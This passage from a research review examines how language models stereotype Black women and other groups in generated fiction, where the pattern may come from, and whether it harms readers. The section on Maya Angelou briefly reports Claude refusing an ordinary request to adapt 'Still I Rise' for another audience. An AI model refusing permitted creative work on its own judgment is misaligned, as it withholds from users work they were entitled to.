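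The same researchers also asked the models for tweets in African American English without specifying the writer's race. They read 250 tweets from each model and found the topics generally unproblematic. Asking for the dialect alone may therefore not be enough to produce the hardship plot. But a tweet has little room for a plot, and the prompt suggested cheerful topics such as music, sports and friends. The researchers also generated no comparable texts about white speakers.

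Pictures provide better evidence because the text of the prompt can stay exactly the same. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* used an image generator to make sets of four nearly identical scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, and then asked four openly available models for stories, backstories and self-descriptions. None of these prompts mentioned race, but the models often described the Black characters as "Black" or "African-American" and never described the white ones as "white" or "Caucasian".

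LLaVA's descriptions of one scene, a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, come closer to the "strong Black woman" stereotype than the difficult childhoods that the models tended to give Black characters. The words it used mainly for the Black woman include "journey", "strength" and "resilience". Those it used mainly for the white woman include "industrial", "worker" and "project", as if the jumpsuit were work clothes.

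This contrast comes from 18 texts per picture, all from one of the four models. Another model, miniGPT-4, associated "determined" and "confident" with the white woman in the same scene. The experiment shows that a model can bring up strength without a racial label in the prompt, but it is poor evidence that models do this regularly for Black women.

### Haitian characters

Researchers have also looked for the hardship plot in stories about other groups. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) asked Mistral Medium, a model from a French company, for stories in Haitian Creole about Haitian and French characters, using 150 first names from each country. The model then picked five adjectives for the character in each story, and the researchers used the z-score method from *Marked Personas* to find the adjectives typical of each nationality.

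| | Haitian characters | French characters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and work | hardworking, resilient, persevering, strong, determined | methodical, organised |
| Feeling and manner | generous, modest, devoted, quiet | melancholic, sensitive, thoughtful, calm, reserved |
| Relation to others | responsible, affectionate | independent, courteous |

In the model's fiction, a Haitian called Wilson gets up, washes with water from a container, and puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. Hugo, a Frenchman, has a slight headache after watching a film on his sofa, and drinks a black coffee standing up. Clervilsson and Guo conclude that the model portrays Haitians as admirable for overcoming adversity and gives French characters a wider range of personalities.

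The Haitian adjectives resemble the strong Black woman's strength and care for others. But independence and composure, also part of the stereotype, appear among the French adjectives. The adjectives describe men and women together, and both printed stories about Haitians have male heroes.

The example prompts state the character's nationality as well as the name, so names alone may not have caused the difference. The contrast was weaker but still present when the prompts used a national dish or a musician instead. Prompts with Haitian food produced "resilient" and "hardworking", along with "greedy" and "desperate", while those with French food produced "delicate" and "gourmet". Because Mistral both wrote the stories and chose the adjectives, its choices may have exaggerated the patterns in its stories. The researchers checked some of the stories by hand and found that they broadly supported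 the trends.

This study extends the pattern beyond American women, but it can't show that models write the same story about every minority. Most Haitians are Black, and Haiti is much poorer than France. A comparison with characters from a poor country whose people are not mostly Black would help separate the effect of race from that of poverty.

### Trans and non-binary characters

Research on gender and sexuality provides a clearer test because it can leave race out. For *AI constructs gendered struggle narratives*, Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) had OpenAI's 4o and o1 write 160 college application essays. When the prompt referred to a marginalised gender identity, the essay was more often about overcoming society's bias or contributing to the applicant's own community. Those themes correspond to two of the four traits in the strong Black woman stereotype, except that the prejudice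 is about gender instead of race.

American college essays already encourage applicants to dramatise their hardships, which could make all the essays focus more on struggle. That alone would not explain a difference between applicants, since every text compared was a college essay.

Women and non-binary people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) complained that ChatGPT reduced non-binary characters in its stories to their struggles. One said it would never include a trans character "unless explicitly asked for it". These are opinions rather than counts, but they describe the same two problems as the research on race. Characters are left out unless someone mentions their identity, and then they are preoccupied with it.

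In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested whether the label itself causes the preoccupation. A queer character in a prompt usually has a label such as "gay", while other characters are simply men or women, so the difference in the model's answers might come from having any label at all. They therefore added a third group with labels such as "cis man", meaning a man who is not trans.

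They used four openly available models and five ordinary settings, including a talk with a landlord, a visit to the doctor and a chat with a friend. Most of the results were conversations rather than stories. A program sorted them by topic, and the researchers then compared the groups with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

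P and Q are the shares of each topic in the two groups, and M is their average. KL measures how badly one distribution predicts another. For example, if 60% of the queer characters' answers are about family conflict and 40% about holiday plans, while the other group's shares are 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.21. The scale runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the groups have no topics in common.

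In every model and setting, queer characters discussed significantly different topics from both unlabelled characters and those labelled as not queer. When a friend asked about the holidays, a cis man written by Gemma planned a small gathering with his ageing parents, while a gay man recalled an aunt asking at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". In medical conversations, queer patients disproportionately discussed sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Letters of recommendation were an exception, with much the same themes for everyone.

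The extra label therefore can't account for the whole difference. The Brazilian studies of Black and white heroines support this, since their prompts named both races and the white women still left to paint by the sea. The difference seems to depend on which group the label names. *We Don't Talk About That*, by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, likewise found that models writing in Swedish and English often treat dominant identities as the default.

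### Groups with a different story

Giving a character a minority label does not always lead to a story about hardship. In *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) asked GPT-4 for stories about a young girl, repeating each of their experiments ten times. When they made the girl Chinese, the stories were full of dynasties, dragons and traditional paintings. GPT-4 stereotyped her through her culture, and Lim and Pérez-Ortiz mention no struggle against prejudice.

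They also had GPT-4 list ten words for a named person. For African American names, it often combined "professional" with words such as "rhythmic" and "soulful". This stereotype is also positive, but it is about music rather than endurance.

In another variation, from the audit of 500,000 outputs, characters described as Native American had the more powerful role in 19 stories, and in 18 of those stories they taught someone an old craft or hobby. In one, written by ChatGPT 4, a character named Dale shows a friend from New York how to make dreamcatchers and tells stories about his ancestors. Inuit characters, by contrast, were nearly always patients waiting for a doctor.

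Ancestors are prominent in the stories about Black women, and they also appear in Dale's story, but in a different role. The Black heroines draw the courage to face racism from their ancestors, while Dale gets old knowledge to share from his. Someone who counted only the word "ancestors" might conclude that the two groups get the same plot.

### Resilience in almost everyone

Models may also find resilience nearly everywhere. *Whose Story Gets Told?* gave three small open models 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives, and asked for a summary of each interview and a list of the person's values. Resilience was one of the most common themes, even when the prompt didn't state who was speaking.

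The researchers then added a sentence that identified the speaker as, for example, a Black woman, and calculated the change for each value:

change = share of interviews given that value with the label − share without it

Because the interviews stayed the same, any change had to come from the label. If models always associated Black women with endurance, the label should have raised values such as perseverance. But the one shift that the researchers single out for Black women is a drop in perseverance in Llama 3.2-3B.

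This is good evidence against the idea that the words "Black woman" make a model emphasize strength in any text. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because a model can invent a character's whole life in a story but has to follow what someone said in a summary. Resilience may also have been so common without the label that it had little room to rise.

### Three explanations

Language models may write strong Black heroines because they tend to write uplifting endings whoever the character is, because they write a hardship plot for any marked group, or because they have learned something particular about Black women. Comparing stories about different groups could help distinguish these explanations, since each predicts a different result.

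| Explanation | White women | Black men and other minority women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for uplifting endings | As resilient as everyone else | As resilient as everyone else | As resilient as everyone else |
| Hardship plot for marked groups | Little struggle against prejudice | Much struggle against prejudice | Much struggle against prejudice |
| Something particular to Black women | Few of the four traits | Some of the traits, less often combined | Inherited strength and a duty to inspire, often together |

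The explanations are compatible. A tendency toward uplifting endings could explain why the character triumphs, the marked identity could explain why she faces prejudice, and an association specific to Black women could explain why a grandmother appears in the story.

The most useful experiment would give the same model the same plain request for a story about a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man. Readers who didn't know the purpose would count each trait separately. The part that is particular to Black women is then:

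extra effect = (Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)

Suppose 60% of Black heroines have a duty to inspire others, compared with 45% of Black heroes and 10% of white characters of either sex. The gap between Black and white characters is then 50 percentage points for women and 35 for men. The extra effect for Black women is the difference between those gaps, 15 points. The other 35 points of the women's gap would come with being Black, regardless of the character's sex.

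Measuring this difference between differences takes a large sample. With 200 stories per group, the margin of error could be as large as 14 points either way, and with 1,000 it would shrink to about 6. The experiment should also include Latina, Asian, Native American and trans women, because a trait that Black women share with them isn't specific to Black women, even if Black men lack it. It needs a group with no racial label, as in *Unequal Voices*, and some prompts about an everyday subject such as repairing a clock.

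No known study includes all these groups, but existing results rule out the simplest answers. A tendency to write uplifting endings probably explains why so many characters are determined and brave, but it can't explain why GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship much more often for African Americans than for white Americans when Lee and colleagues used the same prompts for both.

The idea that models give marked groups a hardship plot explains more. In the same experiment, Asian and Hispanic Americans also had far more hardship than white Americans. The words about hard work in Cheng and colleagues' stories about Latine characters also fit this idea, as do the essays for trans and non-binary applicants. But the differences between minorities are too large for models to be applying a single plot equally to all of them, and the Chinese girl with her dragons hardly fits it.

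The evidence that the pattern is specific to Black women is weaker. In Lutz and colleagues' word lists, words about strength appeared for both Black women and Black men. "Ancestors" appeared only for women, but it may have just missed the top ten for men. A sense of duty to others may not be especially associated with women either, since "community" was only on the men's list.

Endurance without help is another promising trait to test. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz found that GPT-4's heroines generally had mentors and companions, while its male heroes tended to manage alone. A Black heroine who managed alone would therefore depart from the usual pattern for women. But the Black heroines in the Brazilian stories often had networks of support, and the study of those stories compared them only with white women. Stories about Black men from the same models would show whether male characters also inherit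 their courage from their grandmothers.

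## Does the pattern come from the training data or from later training?

No known study has traced the strong Black woman stereotype in model fiction to its source. The most likely explanation is that both stages of training contribute. People wrote about Black women's strength and about racism long before language models existed, so a model could learn the pattern just by predicting text. Post-training could then discourage insults but not compliments, and reduce the variety of stories the model writes. Some evidence supports each step, but most of it comes from experiments on other subjects.

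### Why "Black woman" can call up a story about racism

Authors tend to leave out a character's race unless it matters to the plot. The words "Black woman" will therefore appear in a model's training data mostly in stories about race, even if most stories about Black women are about something else.

The invented counts below show how large this effect can be. They describe 1,000 human-written stories with Black heroines. The words "Black woman" appear in 90% of the stories about racism and in 10% of the others.

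| | All stories | Stories with the words "Black woman" |
|---|---|---|
| About racism | 200 | 180 |
| About something else | 800 | 80 |
| **Share about racism** | **20%** | **69%** |

The general formula is:

share = (r × m) / (r × m + (1 − r) × n)

Here r is the share of all stories that are about racism, m is the chance that an author states the heroine's race in such a story, and n is that chance in any other story. In the example, this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

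A model that imitated these texts exactly would write about racism 69% of the time when a prompt asked for "a Black woman". The 720 ordinary stories without the label are still in its training data, but the model would draw on them less in response to that prompt. This can happen even if no author is prejudiced, since each may have had a good reason to mention race or leave it out.

This can explain why the plot is about racism, but not why the heroine gets her courage from her grandmother. By the same reasoning, "a white woman" should also lead to racial themes, since authors write it even more rarely, and often because the story is about race. That is only partly correct. GPT-3.5's story about a white man on his porch thinking about his unearned advantages fits, but the Brazilian studies found white heroines who leave the office to paint by the sea.

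How much a racial label affects a model's output also depends on what the model is writing. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predict how Americans with particular traits would answer an opinion survey. When a prompt gave two traits, such as race and political party, the predictions usually reflected only one of them. They were especially unlikely to reflect race and religion, although these had the strongest influence on real people's answers.

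A racial label that can dominate a short story may have almost no effect on a survey answer. This is easier to explain if models learned to associate Black women with strength from particular kinds of text, such as fiction and inspirational writing, than if they treated race as important everywhere.

### Strong heroines in human writing

Publishers may have made stories about racism more common in print. In a 1950 essay, *What White Publishers Won't Print*, the novelist Zora Neale Hurston argued that publishers wanted to make money and believed white readers had little curiosity about the inner lives of Black people. She said publishers therefore avoided love stories about Black characters unless the plot involved racial tension.

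Bonil and colleagues cite Hurston's essay for its criticism of stereotypes that portray people without depth, but its argument about money is just as relevant here. If publishers turned down ordinary romances and bought stories of racial conflict, published books would overrepresent conflict even if every author had stated every character's race.

Black writers also created strong heroines. In *Saints, Sinners, Saviors* (2001), the literary scholar Trudier Harris examined how strength became the dominant trait of Black women in African American literature, partly in response to degrading images of them. One such character is Lena Younger, the mother in Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun*. Harris admired many of these works but argued that the emphasis on strength had limited what a Black female character could be.

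A model could therefore learn the stereotype from excellent books by Black authors. A play or novel is long enough to show how strength can harm a woman and the people around her. A model's story of a few hundred words may show her strength but leave out any doubts about it.

Television drama has similar characters. *Mammy to Multidimensional*, an undergraduate project by Ealey at Elon University, examined two episodes from each of five American series first broadcast in 1982 or later. It looked for six traits: resilience, emotional toughness, independence, nurturing, self-sacrifice and assertiveness. In all five series, a Black woman was the main caretaker or emotional support for someone else.

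Among the television series Ealey studied, the newer ones gave "Strong Black Woman" characters more depth. In *St. Elsewhere*, from the 1980s, Dr Roxanne Turner shows no emotion as a mother weeps over her son. In *I'll Fly Away*, from the early 1990s, the housekeeper Lilly Harper takes her birthday off but ends up comforting her employer's tearful son, who thinks she should have spent it with him. Beth Pearson in the newer *This Is Us* looks after her husband and children but also has thoughts and interests of her own.

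Ten episodes are too few to describe 45 years of television, and the project had no white characters for comparison. A doctor may also stay calm because she is at work. Still, Dr Turner's composure is a clear case of emotional restraint, the part of the stereotype that researchers have seldom found in model fiction. If models had simply copied television's strong Black women, restraint should be more common in their stories.

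A shortage of roles for Black women doesn't seem to explain the narrow range of characters. Ealey cites a 2025 figure that Black women had 22.8% of women's speaking roles in scripted media, more than their share of American women. That figure covers only the number of roles, not what the characters did. A language model also learns about television mainly from scripts, reviews, episode summaries and fan writing, which may describe a character more simply than the programme did.

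*The social AI author* offers the closest comparison between generated writing and real literary work. Roland and colleagues simulated 101 authors based on real American writers and compared the results with the writers' own work. The simulated authors' writing reduced identity largely to a contrast between Black and white, with less variety within each group. This suggests that a model can lose variety that its human sources had. Because the study examined authors' identities rather than heroines, it can't show how much more often a model would portray a Black woman as strong.

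### What the training data contains

Fiction is only a small part of what a model learns from. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its model OLMo 3. The main training set has about 3.89 billion documents, of which 33 million, less than 1%, are labeled "Literature". Most of what the model learned about Black women therefore probably came from other sources, such as news, essays, biographies and teaching material, where one would expect to find inspirational lives and explicit mentions of race.

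Black literature may influence language models less than its quality would suggest. Rettberg and Wigers cite a 2023 study by Chang and others that found ChatGPT and GPT-4 contained more information about popular novels by white Americans than about novels by Black Americans. They also note that the English Wikipedia, another common source of training text, has disproportionately few articles about Black people. A model with detailed information about only a few Black novels has fewer examples of Black heroines who are vain, lazy, funny or bored.

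Training sets also contain little writing in the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 openly available training sets. They found that African American Language, their term for these varieties, was underrepresented in all 12 and made up only 0.007% of the documents in one. They also judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4, a widely used collection of web text, might be inappropriate for a model to generate and might reinforce harmful stereotypes.

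Filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers use programs to remove web documents that seem toxic, badly written or in the wrong language. Deas and colleagues found that most of these filters were more likely to keep texts in what they call White Mainstream English. A filter may therefore remove an affectionate family argument or a joke in dialect but keep a newspaper profile of a civil rights leader.

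Filters could strengthen or weaken the stereotype. In the invented example, 260 stories contain the words "Black woman", and 180 of them are about racism. If a filter removed half of the other 80 because of their dialect, and a tenth of those about racism, the share about racism would rise from 69% to 80%. But stories about racism often contain slurs, so a filter for toxic language might remove half of those stories and only a tenth of the others. The share would then fall to 56%. Nobody appears to have measured which happens to stories about Black women.

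The choice of training text can also make a model more positive. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) took models trained on different datasets and compared their texts with Wikipedia articles about the same groups. Models trained on FineWeb, a large set of filtered web pages, tended to be more positive about every ethnicity, while those trained on the researchers' own dataset, HC4, were more neutral. So flattering descriptions don't necessarily come from post-training. But the study measured only whether texts were positive, not whether Black women were praised for different things.

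Bonil and colleagues attribute the contrast they found between Black and white heroines to the training data. They argue that models reproduce associations in their data without understanding them, and point out that models from different companies, with different data, wrote similar plots. But they tested only finished models, which had also been through post-training. The similar plots could come from similar books and web pages in the training data, or from similar post-training.

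A larger study has the same problem. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. They found more than 1,500 associations between characters' traits and asked people in the UK which ones reinforced harmful stereotypes. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, and the researchers suggested that shared training data and similar post-training were responsible.

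About half of the harmful associations that a model produced occurred in only one or two of the ten languages. This may suggest that the associations are more likely to come from the training text than from a single set of values taught in post-training. But each prompt specified only one trait of the main character, so none specified a Black woman.

### What models write about Maya Angelou

Chatbots' descriptions of the poet Maya Angelou show how hard it is to separate the two causes. For *Decoding the Black Box*, researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek about thirty prompts on Angelou's life and three of her poems, requesting facts, an analysis or a new version of a poem.

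"Resilience" appeared 61 times in ChatGPT's answers, 29 times in DeepSeek's and at most 22 times in Claude's. All three chatbots praised Angelou and used words such as "profound" and "powerful". ChatGPT and Claude described Angelou's life as a rise from hardship to success. Their answers also covered politics, including the civil rights movement, inequality and Angelou's criticism of materialism.

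The facts about Angelou must have come largely from the training data. Biographers, teachers and reviewers have often praised her poems for their strength. A model trained on this praise would use the word "resilience" even if no one had rated its answers.

Other differences look more like the result of post-training. ChatGPT rewrote all three poems on request. Claude rewrote one but refused to adapt "Still I Rise" for another audience, saying that the poem's power came from "Black experience, resistance, and triumph". Claude may have refused because of a rule about respecting Black writers, but when the researchers asked for a "companion" poem instead, it still wrote about resilience and dignity.

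The word counts can't show whether the pattern comes from the training data or from later training. The researchers didn't test the models before post-training. They also changed the wording of their prompts as each conversation went on, and they reported total counts, which depend partly on how much each chatbot wrote.

### Why post-training might keep the compliments

In post-training, raters will usually give a low rating to an insult to Black women, but probably not to a story about a wise, brave Black woman who inspires her neighbours, especially if they see only one. To notice the stereotype, a rater would have to read dozens of these stories and compare them with stories about white women.

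Cheng and colleagues made a similar argument about the personas they collected in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had published its instructions for raters of some earlier models. The item in those instructions closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "Denigrates a protected class". Praise for a Black woman's strength does not denigrate anyone, so raters who followed the instructions could have left it unflagged.

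Cheng and colleagues also suspected that efforts to reduce bias had added some of the praise. In GPT-3.5's personas, "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of Black people, and "independent" only of women. These words contradict older stereotypes of these groups as lacking power or independence. They explain why such praise can be a problem using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in conversation should say only what is relevant. A reader who is told that a Black woman is independent, but never told this about a white man, may conclude that independence is surprising in her.

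However, Cheng and colleagues do not present this as an established cause. They list the training data, OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias and other parts of the model as possible sources. They note that Americans' own ethnic stereotypes had become less negative over time, so the models may only have reflected recent writing. The models they tested also differed from those in OpenAI's published account, so they conclude that it is hard to say anything definite about the mechanism.

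Their results for two versions of GPT-3.5 somewhat weaken the case that post-training causes the pattern. They used lists of stereotypes about several ethnic groups to compare text-davinci-003, the main version in the study, with the older text-davinci-002. The older version generally used more of the listed words, though one might expect it to use fewer if later training added stereotypes. But the lists leave out many flattering stereotypes, and OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the post-training between versions.

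*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that group differences can survive post-training. The study compared base models, which have not had post-training, with versions trained to follow instructions. It used prompts that combined an occupation with traits such as race or gender, and scored how much expertise the answers showed. Instruction training generally raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the groups, so the differences must have been present already. The same could be true of the strong Black woman stereotype, although the expertise shown in an answer is quite different from the plot of a story.

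### How post-training narrows fiction

Post-training has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that meet some standard. OLMo's developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage its writing changes.

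In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the smaller OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, including creative writing. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and calculated the effective number of different answers, which would be 1 if all the answers had the same meaning and 16 if they had nothing in common.

For variety in creative writing, the base model scored 6.9 and two versions that had been through all the training stages scored about 2.6, but an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A version that added only reinforcement learning to the base model kept almost all of its variety, but the judge preferred that version's stories only about half the time.

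The stage at which the models lost variety depended on their training examples. Averaged over all tasks, the version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. The reasoning version learned from answers by only two other models, while the direct version learned from a wider mix of sources.

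The distinction between training data and later training is blurry because later training uses data too. The direct version's examples came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same models that described Black women as descended from warriors and generations of strong women. If the examples included similar descriptions, OLMo could have learned the stereotype from OpenAI's models. Nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

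In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of variation is lost. They cut off human-written short stories at four different points and had four versions of a larger OLMo model continue them. A program then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table shows approximate results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Sentences expressing | Human authors | Before post-training | After all stages |
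|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| No strong emotion | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base OLMo model wrote more dramatically than the human authors, but after post-training it wrote much more calmly than they did. The sadness and warmth of its writing changed less. Models from three other developers also became less dramatic after post-training, so the effect is not specific to OLMo.

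A calmer style could make any heroine seem composed, including a Black woman under attack. Researchers who find such a heroine should check whether white heroines are just as calm. The drop in conflict fits less well with the rest of the stereotype, since a story about defeating racists needs some conflict. After post-training, models might still write plots about racism but describe it in milder language, with an inspiring speech instead of a fight. Li and colleagues did not examine characters' race, and they say their results show where the writing changed but not why.

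Narrowing also can't explain why a model keeps writing one story rather than another. A model could become repetitive by giving every heroine, Black or white, the same story, such as one in which she goes to paint by the sea. The stereotype requires the model to settle on different stories for Black and white women.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

One study has traced a habit in model fiction through the training data, though the habit is unrelated to race. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from a version of OLMo and three small commercial models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompts simply asked for a story. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half had a lighthouse.

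Hamilton and Mimno then counted these words in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data. The table shows how often three of them appear per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in the main training data | Fiction in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

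"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in novels. The name was more common in the post-training data than in ordinary fiction, but still rare. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The words appeared in 3% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8% of those used for preference training and about 11% of those used for reinforcement learning.

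A few examples may therefore have a very large effect on what a model writes. Many of the other stories in the post-training data were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, without having tested it, that models learned to avoid copyrighted characters and sex, and that gentle stories about lighthouse keepers were among the safest that remained.

A story about a strong Black woman could be a safe choice in the same way. It has a respectable heroine, a clear moral and a happy ending, and few raters would object to it. Almost no human novelist writes about Elias the lighthouse keeper, so the main training data can't easily explain him. But many people have written about strong Black women, so a model could have learned about them before post-training began.

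The lighthouse study also shows why counting human-written stories would not be enough. Even if 30% of the stories about Black women in a training set fitted the stereotype, it might appear in 5% or 90% of the finished model's stories about them.

### Tests that could separate the causes

The most useful experiment would give the same prompt to a model before and after post-training. A finished model can't reveal how it got its habits, as a simple calculation shows. Post-training can be thought of as multiplying the odds of one kind of story:

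odds after = odds before × preference factor

Suppose that a base model writes about triumph over racism in 69% of its stories about Black women, as in the invented example. The odds of such a story are 180 to 80, or 2.25. If post-training multiplies those odds by four, they become 9 to 1, and the model writes such stories 90% of the time. Now suppose that another base model writes them only 10% of the time, at odds of 1 to 9. Post-training that multiplied its odds by 81 would also bring it to 90%. The two finished models would write these stories equally often, although the pattern would come mostly from the training data in the first and mostly from post-training in the second.

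Researchers would need stories about white women as well, because post-training might make every heroine more triumphant. What matters is the gap between Black and white heroines at each stage:

| What happens to the gap | Likely source |
|---|---|
| It is just as large before post-training | The main training data |
| It appears only after post-training | Post-training |
| It exists before and then grows | Both |
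| It exists before and then shrinks | The main training data, with post-training as a partial remedy |

Base models continue text instead of following requests, which is a likely reason OPT and BLOOM failed to produce usable personas. A better method would be to give every version the opening lines of a story, or a heading such as "A short story about a Black woman", and let it continue. Li and colleagues used story openings successfully, but they also told the later models to continue the story. They checked separately whether this difference affected the results, and a study of the stereotype would need to do the same.

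Cost should not be an obstacle, since the OLMo versions are free to download and Hamilton and Mimno paid only $180 for their 20,000 stories. Reading the results carefully would take much longer than generating them.

Researchers could also search open training data for the stereotype itself. They would have to find fiction about Black women, including stories that identify the heroine only by her name or family, and have people check it for inherited strength, plots centered on racism, endurance without help and a duty to inspire. Searching only for the words "Black woman" would miss ordinary stories that don't use the phrase. The stereotype may arise partly because prompts that use the phrase don't draw on those stories either.

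Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred ones. Comparing these with the rejected answers could show whether the people or programs that chose between them favoured strong Black heroines. If both kinds of answer fitted the stereotype equally often, such a preference would be an unlikely cause of the pattern. To prove that certain examples matter, researchers would have to remove them, repeat the training and see whether the stories change.

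Finally, researchers could ask human authors to write stories from the same prompts. Cheng and colleagues compared models with people only on personas. Li and colleagues used a collection of stories that 28 recruited writers wrote from detailed prompts, so such a project is practical. It should include Black and white writers, who may know different stories about Black women and have different reasons for telling them. It should also ask for stories about white women, for the same reason as in the experiment with models.

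The human stories might show that the wording of the request is one cause of the pattern. A person asked for "a story about a Black woman" may reasonably assume that her race is supposed to matter, since the request mentions almost nothing else. If most writers also wrote about racism, ancestors and a lesson for the next generation, the model would be responding to the request much as people do.

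## Is a story about strength harmful?

A story about strength may be harmful, but the evidence is indirect. Using surveys and interviews, researchers have linked parts of the strong Black woman ideal, especially hiding one's feelings, to depression and a reluctance to seek help. However, they asked women about their own lives. Bonil and colleagues, who criticise models' stories in the most detail, did not test how the stories affect readers.

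The argument for harm has three steps:

1. Readers who keep meeting strong Black heroines come to expect strength from real Black women, and Black women come to expect it of themselves.
2. When people expect a woman to be strong, she hides her distress.
3. Because others don't see that she needs help, she doesn't get it.

### Repetition and expectations

The best experimental evidence that generated content can influence people comes from research on images. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* found that ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva exaggerated stereotypes about sex and race across 1,110 images produced in 2024. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, people were more likely to choose a stereotypical image when they were offered more of them.

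Part of this would happen even if people chose at random. They would pick a stereotypical image 75% of the time when three of the four images are stereotypical, and 25% of the time when only one is. But people's existing biases also affected their choices. The researchers concluded that offering fewer stereotypical images could reduce biased beliefs as well as biased choices.

Telling people about the stereotypes could lead them to correct themselves when a stereotype seemed harmful, but not when it seemed harmless. Many people would probably see the "strong Black woman" stereotype as harmless, since it sounds like a compliment. If so, a warning label on a story about such a character might do little to make readers correct themselves.

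Choosing a picture is very different from absorbing a lesson from fiction. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, argue that stories could affect readers too, particularly students. They examined the 150,000 school stories from the 500,000-output audit, picked out the worst examples, and compared them with findings from psychology. Their argument rests on those findings. They did not measure the stories' effects on readers, and they call for research that would.

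Two of the experiments they cite use priming, in which researchers expose people to words or ideas and then look for a change in behaviour. In a 2006 experiment by Steele and Ambady, women saw words such as "dress" and "lipstick" too briefly to notice them, and afterwards said they preferred the arts to maths. Women who had seen words such as "suit" and "razor" did not. In a 1999 experiment by Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, Asian American women did better on a maths test after reading text that reminded them of being Asian, and worse after text that reminded them of being women.

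The 1999 result is more relevant because it involves a positive stereotype, that Asians are good at maths, which improved the women's scores. If the strong Black woman stereotype worked the same way, a story about a strong Black woman might help a Black woman who read it persevere for an afternoon. That would be useful if she had an exam, but harmful if it led her to put off seeing a doctor she needed. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many priming results, so even this short-term effect is uncertain.

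Vassel and colleagues also give an example of praise that makes success seem surprising. In a story by ChatGPT 4, Ben, a Native American economics student who "defied stereotypes", wins a national competition and a full scholarship to Harvard, and inspires people back home. The researchers object that stories like this treat a successful Native American student as an extreme rarity. Black heroines in stories by language models often have the same duty to inspire others.

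Text can also affect how people treat others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) cites research in which biased text and images about Black people influenced participants' judgements in simulated criminal cases. This supports the idea that reading can change expectations, though a story that praises its heroine may not have the same effect.

For most Black women, a chatbot would be a late and minor source of the expectation to be strong. Women interviewed for *The Consequence of the Cape* said that people inside and outside their culture expected strength from them. One, aged between 18 and 26, recalled that nobody could really express emotions when she was growing up, and that anyone who did got yelled at. A generated story may reinforce what she learned at home, but the two influences would be hard to separate. The story might matter more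 to readers who know few Black women.

### Hiding distress

Better evidence links the ideal of strength to hidden distress. BET (2019) quoted the researcher Jasmine Abrams about a study of Black women that she wrote with two colleagues. She singled out self-silencing, which includes holding in negative emotions and pretending to be happy, as "a pathway from strength to depression". In other words, women who feel they have to be strong tend to silence themselves, and self-silencing tends to go with more symptoms of depression.

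Abrams also warned against applying the results to all African American women. A fifth of the participants did not identify as strong Black women.

*Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression* found that older women who suppressed their anger had more symptoms of depression and were more likely to have had depression at some point in their lives. Women with a strong sense of mastery, or control over their lives, had fewer symptoms and a lower lifetime risk. Demands from husbands, children and other relatives also predicted depression.

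*The Strong Black Woman Schema and Mental Health* (2025) appears to contradict this. Among its 135 participants, those who endorsed the ideal more strongly had a weaker sense of mastery, and women with less mastery had more anxiety and depression. One possible explanation is that being able to cope differs from feeling obliged to cope with everything. A woman who takes on her whole family's problems may feel less in control of her own life.

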